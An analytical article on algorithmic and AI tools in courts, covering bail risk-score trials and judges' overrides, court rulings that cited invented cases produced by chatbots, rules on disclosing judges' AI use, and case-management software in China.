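The trial is good evidence that giving commissioners the PSA did not greatly improve their decisions, but it can't rule out a small improvement. If the advice only moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of them, so the error rate could have fallen by at most 5.6 points even if every change had corrected a mistake. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of several points.

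Learning by the commissioner could also have hidden an effect of the PSA. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of all hearings may begin to guess what it would recommend in the others, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this didn't happen, and they restricted their analysis to first arrests to make that assumption more plausible.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations for the result. First, the PSA may have sorted defendants badly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would act the same either way.

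If that estimate is right, no risk score could have achieved much. If the 5.6% of decisions that the PSA changed involved typical defendants, the change affected behaviour in only 5% of them, or about 3 in 1,000 of all cases, which is too few for the trial to have detected.

This also exposes a weakness in how the trial counted mistakes. It counted cash bail as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person also offended on cash bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, criticise risk scores on similar grounds. A score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge does nothing, whereas the judge needs to know whether bail would make a difference. They divide defendants into those who would offend with or without bail, those who would offend in neither case, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with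 it. The PSA cannot distinguish these groups, so two people with a score of 5 could belong to different ones.

### Stricter judges in Utah

Imai and colleagues ran a second trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Utah's judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They read the charges, the arresting officer's account of a paragraph or two, any criminal history they look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

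The PSA was stricter than the commissioners in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges in Utah. Without the PSA, Utah judges released about 20% of the defendants for whom it would have recommended release without bail. With it, they released about 28%. Agreement between decisions and recommendations rose from roughly 42% to 48% of all cases, about as much as in Dane County. The advice therefore had a similar, modest effect on strict judges working from paper and on more lenient commissioners who had just heard both lawyers.

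The Utah judges may have had reasons for being stricter. Among defendants whose judges didn't see the PSA but for whom it would have recommended release, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. The officer's description may have given judges information that the nine factors didn't cover. But Imai and colleagues caution that raw percentages like these can't show whether a decision was right, and defendants within each group also had different scores.

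### Whether judges improve on the tool when they overrule it

A judge who overrides a recommendation may know facts that no database records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. But judges also get tired and notice things that predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour, so an override can add noise rather than information.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges with an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges differ in how many defendants they want to release, so a simple comparison of error rates would confuse strictness with skill. The paper therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 out of 100 defendants, it estimates how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

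Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated them by using the city's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 70% and 10% of those released get into trouble. Another judge releases 80% and 11% get into trouble, and a third releases 90% and 12% do. The trend suggests about 13% would get into trouble if every low-scoring defendant went free. The real estimates also extend such a trend beyond the data, but several ways of extending it gave similar results.

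The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for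 a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The two groups didn't differ in experience or political affiliation, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions. Its recommendations were clearly worse if one unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. Meta's language model Llama 3, which received the same facts as the PSA, was also too strict.

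Much of the disagreement probably comes from the cut-off for recommending cash bail. The PSA recommended it in about 36% of cases, while commissioners set it in about 25%, and a rule that sets more bail will usually set more unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. Dane County could have tested a more lenient table with the same scores, but the benefit would have been limited because the scores were only weakly related to behaviour there.

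### Overrides that follow other goals

Judges sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than better prediction. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the advice in systematic ways. They detected no gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. In the paper's 2019 version, they reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

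Age explains many of the departures. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges regularly treated youth as a reason for leniency. Such leniency looks like a mistake if a study measures only reoffending, but a judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. The judges' leniency only partly offset the higher scores. The Washington Informer reported that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up after the change, and that Black defendants also faced longer sentences.

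Judges' uneven use of a tool can widen racial gaps. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. The gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew because some judges followed lenient advice more than others did.

### Gains that exist only in simulation

The case for giving algorithms more weight relies heavily on the New York bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues built. According to the summary in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, the model predicted who would miss court better than judges did, and using it could have reduced both incarceration and racial disparities.

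No court has used that model to decide whom to release, so these gains come from a simulation. Suppose the model recommends releasing Anna, whom a judge jailed, and jailing Ben, whom the judge released. Ben's record shows whether he missed court, but Anna was in jail, so the researchers have to estimate how she would have behaved from released people with similar records. That estimate will be too favourable if the judge jailed her for something missing from the records, such as threatening a witness during the hearing.

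The simulation also assumes that the model's choices take effect. In Dane County and Virginia, judges often departed from the machine's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that such advice had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How consistent judges are without a tool

Advice that changes little might still be worth having if judges decide erratically without it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions, about factors such as age and earlier warrants, that reproduced the decisions. After excluding cases that no good formula could explain, they found a series that matched at least 85% of decisions for each of 17 magistrates.

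This is less impressive than it sounds. The magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would already do well. The differences between magistrates are more revealing. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. When the researchers matched similar cases, a single magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, well above the 50 to 60% mentioned earlier for two different magistrates. (Two magistrates who refused at random at the county's overall rate would agree about 71% of the time, so the matched cases were probably not typical.)

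A defendant's lawyer could thus predict the decision fairly well after learning which judge will preside, but much less well before. A score shown to every judge could narrow that gap, but only if judges gave it similar weight, and the judges Albright studied did not.

The cases that no formula could explain made up 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read a sample of these files, every one contained a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was missing from the database. Such cases are the best argument for keeping a person involved. If the record wrongly lists a missed court date, the PSA will raise the score every time, so someone has to be able to hear the defendant explain that she was in hospital or that the record belongs to someone else.

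### When judges defer

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, does not seem to be the usual problem in bail courts. Dane County's commissioners departed from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a quarter of cases, and Utah's judges did so in about half. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports a finding that judges in New York City don't follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

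Judges defer to the tool in narrower circumstances, such as close cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would go along with the PSA. Using a score to settle a close case may be reasonable, but it may also mean that the score determines the outcome when the judge is least sure.

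Judges also respond to the risk of blame. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges feeling safer when they can point to the algorithm if something goes wrong. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. They followed the advice more often because it had become the safer choice for them, not because they had come to trust the software.

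The "human in the loop" is the idea that AI is acceptable as long as a person makes the final decision. Critics argue that this person may be there mainly to take the blame. They would rather give software complete, well-defined tasks and leave the rest entirely to judges. The bail studies support part of this criticism. Human review did not reliably improve decisions, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges made them worse.

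But dividing the work between people and the tool is difficult too. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that commissioners should see the PSA only when both scores were relatively high and the violence flag was present. That policy would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point. Letting the tool make the whole decision would remove the judges who outperform it and the person who can correct a false record.

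### From a number to a draft

A bail score such as the PSA gives the commissioner a few numbers while the lawyers supply the facts and arguments, whereas a language model's draft judgment supplies facts, arguments and a conclusion together. A judge who reads the draft before the file first learns about the dispute from the system she is supposed to check, and she may not notice evidence, such as a receipt, that the draft leaves out.

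The fact that judges often override risk scores in bail courts is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a bad draft opinion. A judge can reject a score in a moment but would have to write a new opinion after rejecting a draft. Errors are also harder to see in a draft, since the models wrote sound opinions for both sides of the split appeals.

Research outside law suggests that AI may need to be used differently for drafting and for deciding. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports on MIT research in which people working with AI did best at creating text and images, while AI alone made better decisions than such teams. A model that helps a judge write a judgment could therefore still make her worse at deciding the case.

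The pattern may partly reflect how researchers set up their experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people are better at judging their own accuracy and the AI's when they learn the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, they have little chance to learn when to trust the advice.

The Dane County design would also work for drafts. A court could give judges closed cases, some with a draft and some without, and plant an error, such as a wrong date or a missing exception, in half of the drafts. It could then count how many errors the judges caught and how often they made a correct draft worse. The second count matters because most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city were no better than random.

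### What judges need in order to review advice well

The most obvious requirement for reviewing machine advice is time, though none of these bail studies varied it. Checking a PSA score involves checking nine facts, while checking a ten-page draft judgment involves reading the file and looking up the precedents, which may take nearly as long as writing the judgment. If a court introduces drafts to save time and then assigns each judge more cases, judges lose the time they need to review the drafts.

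Judges also need information that doesn't come from the tool. The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used relevant facts that it lacked. When a tool produces a draft, judges can find such information in the original file and the parties' own arguments. A judge could read those and note a provisional answer before opening the draft. The court could then also see how often drafts change judges' minds.

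Feedback on bail decisions is hard to provide. A judge who releases someone may hear about it if that person commits a crime, but a judge who jails someone unnecessarily never finds out, because the person had no chance to show that release would have been safe. Experience can therefore teach judges to be too strict, and a single notorious case can do so quickly. A court could correct some of this by regularly sending each judge figures on everyone she released, including the many who came back to court. In civil cases, a judge usually learns of a mistake only if somebody appeals, so courts that use AI drafts would need to recheck a random sample of judgments.

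Finally, judges need to be free in practice to refuse the advice. Every judge in these studies had the legal power to refuse it, but those facing an election did so less often. If judges must explain in writing why they depart from the tool's advice but not why they follow it, agreeing becomes easier even when the tool is wrong. A court that wants independent review could ask for a short reason in both cases.

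## Judgments that cited cases that do not exist

To check a drafted ruling, a judge has to open every case it cites. In 2025 and 2026, litigants in South Africa, the United States and Quebec complained about rulings that apparently nobody had checked this way. The rulings cited invented cases, included invented quotations, or named people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Language models produce such errors easily. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) explains that when a user asks for case law, most public chatbots predict what a citation should look like instead of searching a legal database. For a question about spousal support in Ontario, that might be "Smith v. Smith, 2018 ONSC 1234", because Smith is a common surname and ONSC stands for a court that issues many decisions.

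### A dispute over two children's school

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) gives the most detailed account of such errors. A divorced father had agreed to pay for his two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the court in Johannesburg to let him move them to a public school. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) refused and ordered that the children stay in their school. The father wanted to appeal, which would normally suspend the order, so the mother asked the court to enforce it in the meantime. She had to show exceptional circumstances, irreparable harm if the children had to leave, and no irreparable harm to the father if they stayed. In March 2026, the acting judge ruled for her.

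The father appealed against that ruling too. Shortly before the hearing in May, his lawyers filed a note listing 11 discrepancies in it. The senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the list, and the mother's lawyers accepted it. Judge Ingrid Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, also had a court researcher check it. Her own table has 12 entries, which fall into three groups:

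| Kind of error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real case, wrong citation | 8 | The citation for a 2024 ruling leads to an unrelated case from 2021 |
| Real case, wrong or misattributed quotation | 3 | A passage "from" *S v Smith* combines text from two other judgments |
| No such case | 1 | *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which appears in five paragraphs |

The invented case mattered to the outcome. According to Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026), the acting judge cited it for the finding that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable, which was part of what the mother had to prove.

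Software that only checked whether each named case exists would have caught *Lubbe* and missed most of the rest. The wrong citations are also weaker evidence of AI, because people mix up citations too. Opperman's own judgment gives the year of one published case, *Incubeta Holdings v Ellis*, as 2014 in the table of errors and 2024 in a footnote. A case that doesn't exist is much harder to explain as a slip of this kind.

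The acting judge's ruling attributed some of the references to the mother's junior lawyer. Both sides later agreed that the lawyer had supplied none of the incorrect ones, but until then her reputation was at risk for errors she hadn't made.

### What the appeal judges decided

None of the three judges found that the acting judge had used AI. Judge Gregory Wright, joined by Judge Daphny Mahosi, considered the enforcement order correct and saw no need to discuss AI. Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately, so her remarks about AI are not the majority's. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but expressly made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond and she considered it improper to ask him privately.

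Her best-known statement is therefore hypothetical. She would have found a violation of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court, if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She accepted that judges may use AI to summarise, research, edit and help with drafting if they verify the output, but not to reason or decide for them. She also argued that other people must be able to find and check the law. She considered an invented precedent worse in a judgment than in a lawyer's argument, because opposing lawyers normally check each other's citations, but nobody has the job of checking the judge's.

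Both sides agreed that the errors did not make the enforcement order void. Opperman reconsidered the mother's request from the beginning, using real precedents, and reached the same result. She found that the father had created the crisis when he stopped paying the school fees and let the enrolment lapse. The public school he had chosen would also have taught the children in Afrikaans, a language they had never been taught in.

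The court dismissed the appeal and ordered the father, who had exposed the errors, to pay the costs.

Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, and asked it to investigate. She explained that the Judicial Service Commission handles complaints against judges, but it is unclear in law what the commission can do once an acting judge's term has ended. Acting judges remain registered lawyers throughout, so the council can always investigate them. A court could decline to reappoint an acting judge, but that imposes no sanction and puts no findings on the public record.

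### An intern in New Jersey and a clerk in Mississippi

In two American cases, the judges confirmed that their staff had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that a law school intern working for Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, used ChatGPT for legal research. The resulting ruling, in a securities case involving CorMedix, contained made-up quotations. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about the ruling in July 2025, and Neals withdrew it.

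Neals had already prohibited his staff from using AI in legal research and drafting, but only orally. In his letter, quoted by FedScoop, he wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure". He then put the ban in writing. The written rule is clearer, but if someone breaks it, a person still has to check the cited case for the quoted words to catch a false quotation.

In Mississippi, a law clerk to the federal judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the court's file. The resulting opinion referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case. Wingate withdrew it after the litigants noticed the errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports his explanation that the court had published an early draft before the usual review by several lawyers.

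Wingate at first declined to explain the errors publicly. He and Neals gave their accounts in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them to. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, according to his letter, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). This addresses the problem more directly than a ban does. But his office already had a review process in July, and the draft bypassed it. A second reviewer will help only if the office can't publish a draft without the reviewer's approval.

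Opperman wrote that she could find no reported American case in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to AI. She did not mention these two cases, which don't fit her description neatly. Text that AI helped to produce was issued under both judges' names, but neither judge is known to have decided to let AI reason for him.

### Two different cases in Quebec

In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court ruling appeared to cite cases that don't exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes the case as one of commercial fraud, with a judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants are appealing and allege that the ruling cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions.

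Nobody has confirmed that the judge or anyone else used AI, though *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) states it as fact. Nobody therefore knows which check failed, either. The report helped prompt Quebec's courts to adopt guidelines on AI that September.

People sometimes confuse this case with one about a Montreal arbitrator, a private decision-maker who resolves a dispute in place of a court. In April 2026 the Superior Court annulled his award in a dispute involving a health authority. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* reports that the court found that none of the legal references he relied on existed. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court concluded he had delegated part of his decision-making power. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

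### A judge who explained how he used AI

All these cases came to light because somebody noticed a mistake, but the British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed his own use of AI in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The taxpayers, who had brought 11 appeals about capital gains tax, wanted the tax authority to hand over documents. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports that McNall ordered further searches for tax returns and correspondence but refused access to internal papers and confidential communications between states.

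McNall explained in a postscript that he had used AI to summarise the documents. According to McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides on its own secure platform. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use the tool for legal research.

Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes his reasons for thinking the task suitable for AI. He was deciding a separate case management question without a hearing. Everything the parties had to say on it was in their written submissions and the other papers before him. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

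These are good reasons because they make mistakes easier to find. Each party knows what it wrote and can see whether the decision misstates it. If McNall had asked for a summary of a witness's testimony, the tool might have left out a hesitation that made the witness less believable. Not using the tool for legal research also removed the most obvious way it could have invented a precedent.

Checking a summary for accuracy doesn't necessarily reveal what it omits. Suppose a tenant makes three arguments and the summary describes two of them accurately. A judge who checks each sentence of the summary against the file will find nothing false, but may not notice the third argument without reading the tenant's full submission.

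The parties could help catch an AI tool's errors. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. An AI tool summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries before the tool drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. A party would notice at once if a summary left out one of their arguments.

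### Judge, clerk, court administration and vendor

A judge is responsible for a judgment, no matter who drafted it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley compares a judge who blames an intern with a lawyer who blames a paralegal for a bad brief. The comparison is fair about blame, but people who focus only on blaming the judge may overlook changes that would prevent further errors.

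Clerks and interns are often in the best position to catch a false citation. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia asks lawyers for the full text of the decisions they cite, because a lawyer who has only an invented name and citation will have no decision to produce. Judges could ask the same of their own staff. If a clerk had been required to attach every cited case and mark the quoted passage, the search for *Lubbe* would have failed immediately, and the clerk would have found no passage in *S v Smith* that matched the false quotation.

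Court administrators decide what training and tools judges get. The Johannesburg court warns acting judges during their induction not to rely on AI for citations, so if the acting judge did use AI, the warning was not enough. In Quebec, several judges were using AI tools personally, without institutional oversight, by 2024, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). McNall, by contrast, had a tool that his judiciary had approved. Approval protects confidential documents but doesn't make the tool's output accurate.

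Between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions, according to *The missing defendant*. In 113 of those decisions, the person who submitted the citations had no lawyer. The article objects that no court appears to have questioned the companies behind the AI tools, which warn users only that AI can make mistakes.

Like the Wisconsin court's warnings about COMPAS, this doesn't help anyone find an error. A vendor could reduce invented citations for every court, for example by connecting its tool to a legal database and linking each citation to the decision it cites. A court that buys a tool can require these features in the contract. An intern who opens a public chatbot can't set such terms, so the vendor's share of responsibility doesn't reduce the need to check the output.

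### Correcting, appealing or starting again

Withdrawing a faulty ruling is the fastest remedy. The two American judges could do so because the litigants noticed the errors early and the judges still had the cases. But a corrected ruling doesn't necessarily explain what went wrong. The litigants in both cases waited about three months for a public explanation, which was given in reply to a senator.

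On appeal, other judges can decide whether the result was right despite the errors. Opperman could do this from the written file. It would have been harder if the acting judge had relied on his impression of witnesses whom the appeal judges never saw. Appeal judges can also miss the errors. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, a case Opperman discusses, an Indian appeal tribunal upheld a ruling that relied on AI-generated precedents. India's Supreme Court set both decisions aside in July 2026.

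The Indian court took the strictest view, holding that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. Under this rule, the losing party does not have to prove that a fake case changed the judge's mind, which is nearly impossible. The rule also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations.

The Indian rule burdens people who did nothing wrong. Under it, the mother in Johannesburg would have had to ask for enforcement again in the middle of the school year, and the father, who had caused the crisis, would have gained time. The rule also applies only when something fake is found, so a ruling that a machine wrote entirely would stand if its citations were real.

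A court could combine the two approaches by always reconsidering a decision that relied on invented law, and ordering a new hearing only if it can't decide fairly from the file. A party who exposes invented law should arguably not have to pay for that part of the appeal, even if the result stays the same. Otherwise, a tenant with a small deposit at stake has little reason to look for fake cases. Discipline serves a different purpose, since punishing the acting judge would not have changed where the children went to school.

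### When there is no false citation

Suppose the tenant suspects that the judge copied the ruling against her from a chatbot, but every case it cites is real. In *The right to a human judge*, a commentary on the Johannesburg case, the South African law firm Webber Wentzel considers such copying almost impossible to prove. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath of office unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary. The tenant cannot obtain the drafts and prompts that might provide such evidence.

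Her best option is to challenge what the ruling contains or omits. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that the right to a fair hearing includes proper consideration of the case. If the ruling does not address the envelope postmarked on day 40, she can appeal on that ground without knowing whether the judge, a clerk or a chatbot overlooked it. She can also compare the ruling's account of the facts with the file, as the litigants in Mississippi evidently did.

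This fails if the ruling is well reasoned but the judge never decided the case. The chatbot might have written an equally sound ruling for the tenant on another run, as in the experiment with split appeals, but the tenant would have no error to point to. Better tools will make this problem more common, because a tool that cites only real cases removes the clue that exposed most of the rulings described here.

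### Disclosure or the judge's signature

Some courts accept the judge's signature as enough, without disclosure of how the judgment was prepared. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. New Zealand's guidance explicitly says that judges there don't have to disclose chatbot use. Judges don't usually disclose what their clerks contributed either, and the judge who signs a ruling is already responsible for it.

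Milo's own experience is a useful test of the comparison with clerks. In 1999 he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, following the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then revised it substantially. The losing company learned of his role from the bill and challenged the award in court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award and held that the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

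This supports the case for the signature, because help with a draft didn't invalidate the decision. It also shows a drawback of disclosure, since a losing party may challenge a ruling once it learns that someone else wrote the first draft. But the court relied on the parties' agreement that the assistant would do substantive work, and parties can't agree to assistance they don't know about. The arbitrator had also reached his views before Milo started writing, whereas a judge who asks a chatbot for a draft may not have.

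Disclosure can also mislead. Irish Legal News ran a headline suggesting that AI had drafted McNall's ruling, but he described using it only for summaries. If judges had to report every spelling correction, readers would soon ignore the notices. Judges should therefore have to disclose only AI contributions that could affect the result, such as summarising the file, finding precedents or drafting reasons, and should name the tool and the task.

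Webber Wentzel cites media reports that South Africa's draft policy would require roughly this, and the firm knows of no binding rule anywhere that already does. It argues that under such a rule, an appeal court or disciplinary body could test the judge's own account instead of reconstructing what happened in private. A party could also look for the mistakes that a particular use tends to cause, such as a missing argument if the judge used AI to summarize, or an invented precedent if the judge used it for research.

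The case for a limited duty to disclose AI use is stronger than the case for relying on the judge's signature alone. The signature identifies who is responsible but does not show the parties what to check, and McNall needed only a short postscript to do that. However, judges can disclose only what they know about, and Neals said that his intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT. Staff would first have to report their AI use to the judge, and the court would have to keep the prompts and outputs so that an investigator could compare them with the judge's account. A judge could still hide the use of a private chatbot, but hiding it would then be misconduct even if every citation was real.

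## Automated case management in China and Poland

Rules on disclosure cover what a judge does with AI, but software can affect a case before any judge opens the file. Courts use it to sort incoming cases, choose the judge, set dates and find earlier rulings. These tasks don't decide who wins, but a mistake in any of them can change the result without the judge or the parties noticing. Chinese courts have built such tools into judges' daily work and also use them to supervise judges. Poland uses software without machine learning to pick judges at random, and Poles have argued for years about how to check the draw.

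### Affecting a case without deciding it

If the tenant sues for her deposit, sorting determines which procedure she gets. If the software classes her claim as simple, the court may decide it on paper, without a hearing where she could show the judge the envelope postmarked on day 40. A filing tool that misreads her claim form could send it to the wrong court, and a deadline might pass before anyone corrects the mistake.

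Case allocation determines which judge decides a case. Two of the Harris County bail magistrates nearly always disagreed about young defendants, so the bail decision for those defendants depended almost entirely on which of the two heard the case.

Scheduling determines how long people wait for a hearing. A tenant who waits fourteen months instead of two may find that her landlord has gone bankrupt or her witness has moved abroad, and a defendant in custody spends the delay in jail.

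Tools that retrieve similar cases influence which law the judge sees. If most past rulings on deposits applied the old 45-day deadline, a tool that ranks cases by similarity could fill the first page of results with those rulings and put the only ruling that applied the new 30-day deadline on the third page.

When a judge makes a case management decision, the parties usually learn of it and can object. Judge McNall, for example, gave written reasons for his ruling on which documents the British tax authority had to hand over. Software that puts a claim on the wrong track normally gives no reasons, and the parties may not know that there was a choice to make. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless does not classify purely administrative court tools as high-risk.

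### What Chinese courts use

In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) describe China as arguably the most advanced user of AI in adjudication. Its Supreme People's Court has guided a nationwide "Smart Court" programme, in which government-owned systems run inside the courts' software. Some tools save clerical work by classifying electronic files, producing hearing records and separating complex cases from simple ones. Others inform the judge's decision more directly, such as Shanghai's 206 System, which checks whether the evidence in a criminal case meets set standards, flags gaps, and shows the judge sentences from similar cases.

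Faxin 2.0 is a national legal research platform that courts began using in 2020. It sends the judge similar past cases, the relevant law, and the usual range of damages or sentences. These results appear in the judge's case management software, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

Courts in Shenzhen have since introduced a language-model system that helps judges write decisions. Its drafts could influence judges more than a list of similar cases would, because a draft takes more work to reject.

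China's national rules are in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022. Under these rules, AI may never replace the judge, however far the technology advances, and its results are "for supplemental references only". Whoever makes the decision is accountable for it. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

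However, the same article lets courts use AI results as references both in deciding cases and in supervising judges. A later article lists warnings about departures from the usual rulings, along with corruption prevention, under court management. It is therefore unclear whether a judge who refuses the tool's help can also turn off the monitoring.

These still seem to be the main national rules on how courts use AI themselves. The Supreme People's Court issued another document on AI in September 2026, but *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) describes it as covering disputes about AI, such as deepfakes and self-driving car accidents. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists AI as in use nationwide in Chinese criminal justice, with no dedicated legislation and no mandatory or systematic training.

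Much less is known about how often judges follow the recommendations. Lim and Akdemir call the question underexamined and suggest that some judges may adjust a draft just enough to meet the software's requirements but still decide the case as they would have anyway. Much of what follows therefore describes how the systems are supposed to work.

### What happens when a draft departs from past rulings

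Suppose a Chinese judge drafts a judgment awarding 45,000 yuan, but most awards in similar cases on Faxin were between 20,000 and 40,000. According to Lim and Akdemir, the system warns the judge and records the warning under the judge's account. The case may then go to a supervisor for review. The system also records the time of every search and whether the judge accepted or overrode its suggestions, and these records feed into the figures supervisors see. The parties see only the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, so they don't learn about the warning, the range the software suggested, or whether a supervisor's review changed the award.

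The warning can catch a judge's mistake, such as an extra zero or an overlooked statutory limit, before it harms anyone. It can also stop two people with the same injury from getting very different awards because they had different judges. The 2022 rules list this uniformity as an aim.

But the software can detect only that an award is unusual, not whether the judge had a good reason for it. The supervisor's involvement also changes the judge's incentives. Chinese courts evaluate judges partly by how many cases they close, how often higher courts reverse them, and how closely they follow higher courts' guidance. Lim and Akdemir argue that conforming can therefore be a rational career strategy. The American bail judges who often ignored risk scores had no such performance record.

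Warnings can also become stricter over time as judges adjust their awards to avoid them. In an invented example, five past awards are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 yuan, and the software flags any award more than one standard deviation from the average. The average is 30,000 and the standard deviation is about 14,100, so awards from about 15,900 to 44,100 avoid a warning. The judges in five similar new cases would give the same five awards, but those who would award 10,000 and 50,000 move to the nearest edge of that range. If the software recalculates from the new awards, the range shrinks to between about 19,100 and 40,900. An award of 43,000 now triggers a warning when it would not have before, although neither the law nor the injuries have changed.

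A different formula might not have this effect. If the software flagged only the highest and lowest tenth of awards, moving those awards to the edge of the range would leave the range about where it was. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal, but litigants can't challenge it.

The choice of past cases also matters, because Chinese authorities don't publish every ruling and may leave out controversial ones. If 80 courts have rejected notice by text message and 20 have accepted it, but the database contains only the 80 rejections, a judge who wants to accept such notice would appear to be alone. Lim and Akdemir acknowledge that a system serving thousands of courts needs some standard reference points, but they argue that scale doesn't explain the political screening of the data. "Reliability" here partly means agreement with interpretations that the state has approved.

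### Reliable on average or reliable in this case

Lim and Akdemir mainly compare two ideas of reliability. Chinese policy aims for aggregate reliability, meaning that the system as a whole produces consistent and acceptable results. Common-law courts, such as those in the United States, Britain and Australia, aim mostly for reliability in the individual case. They expect each side to challenge the other's facts and citations, and they punish lawyers who submit false ones.

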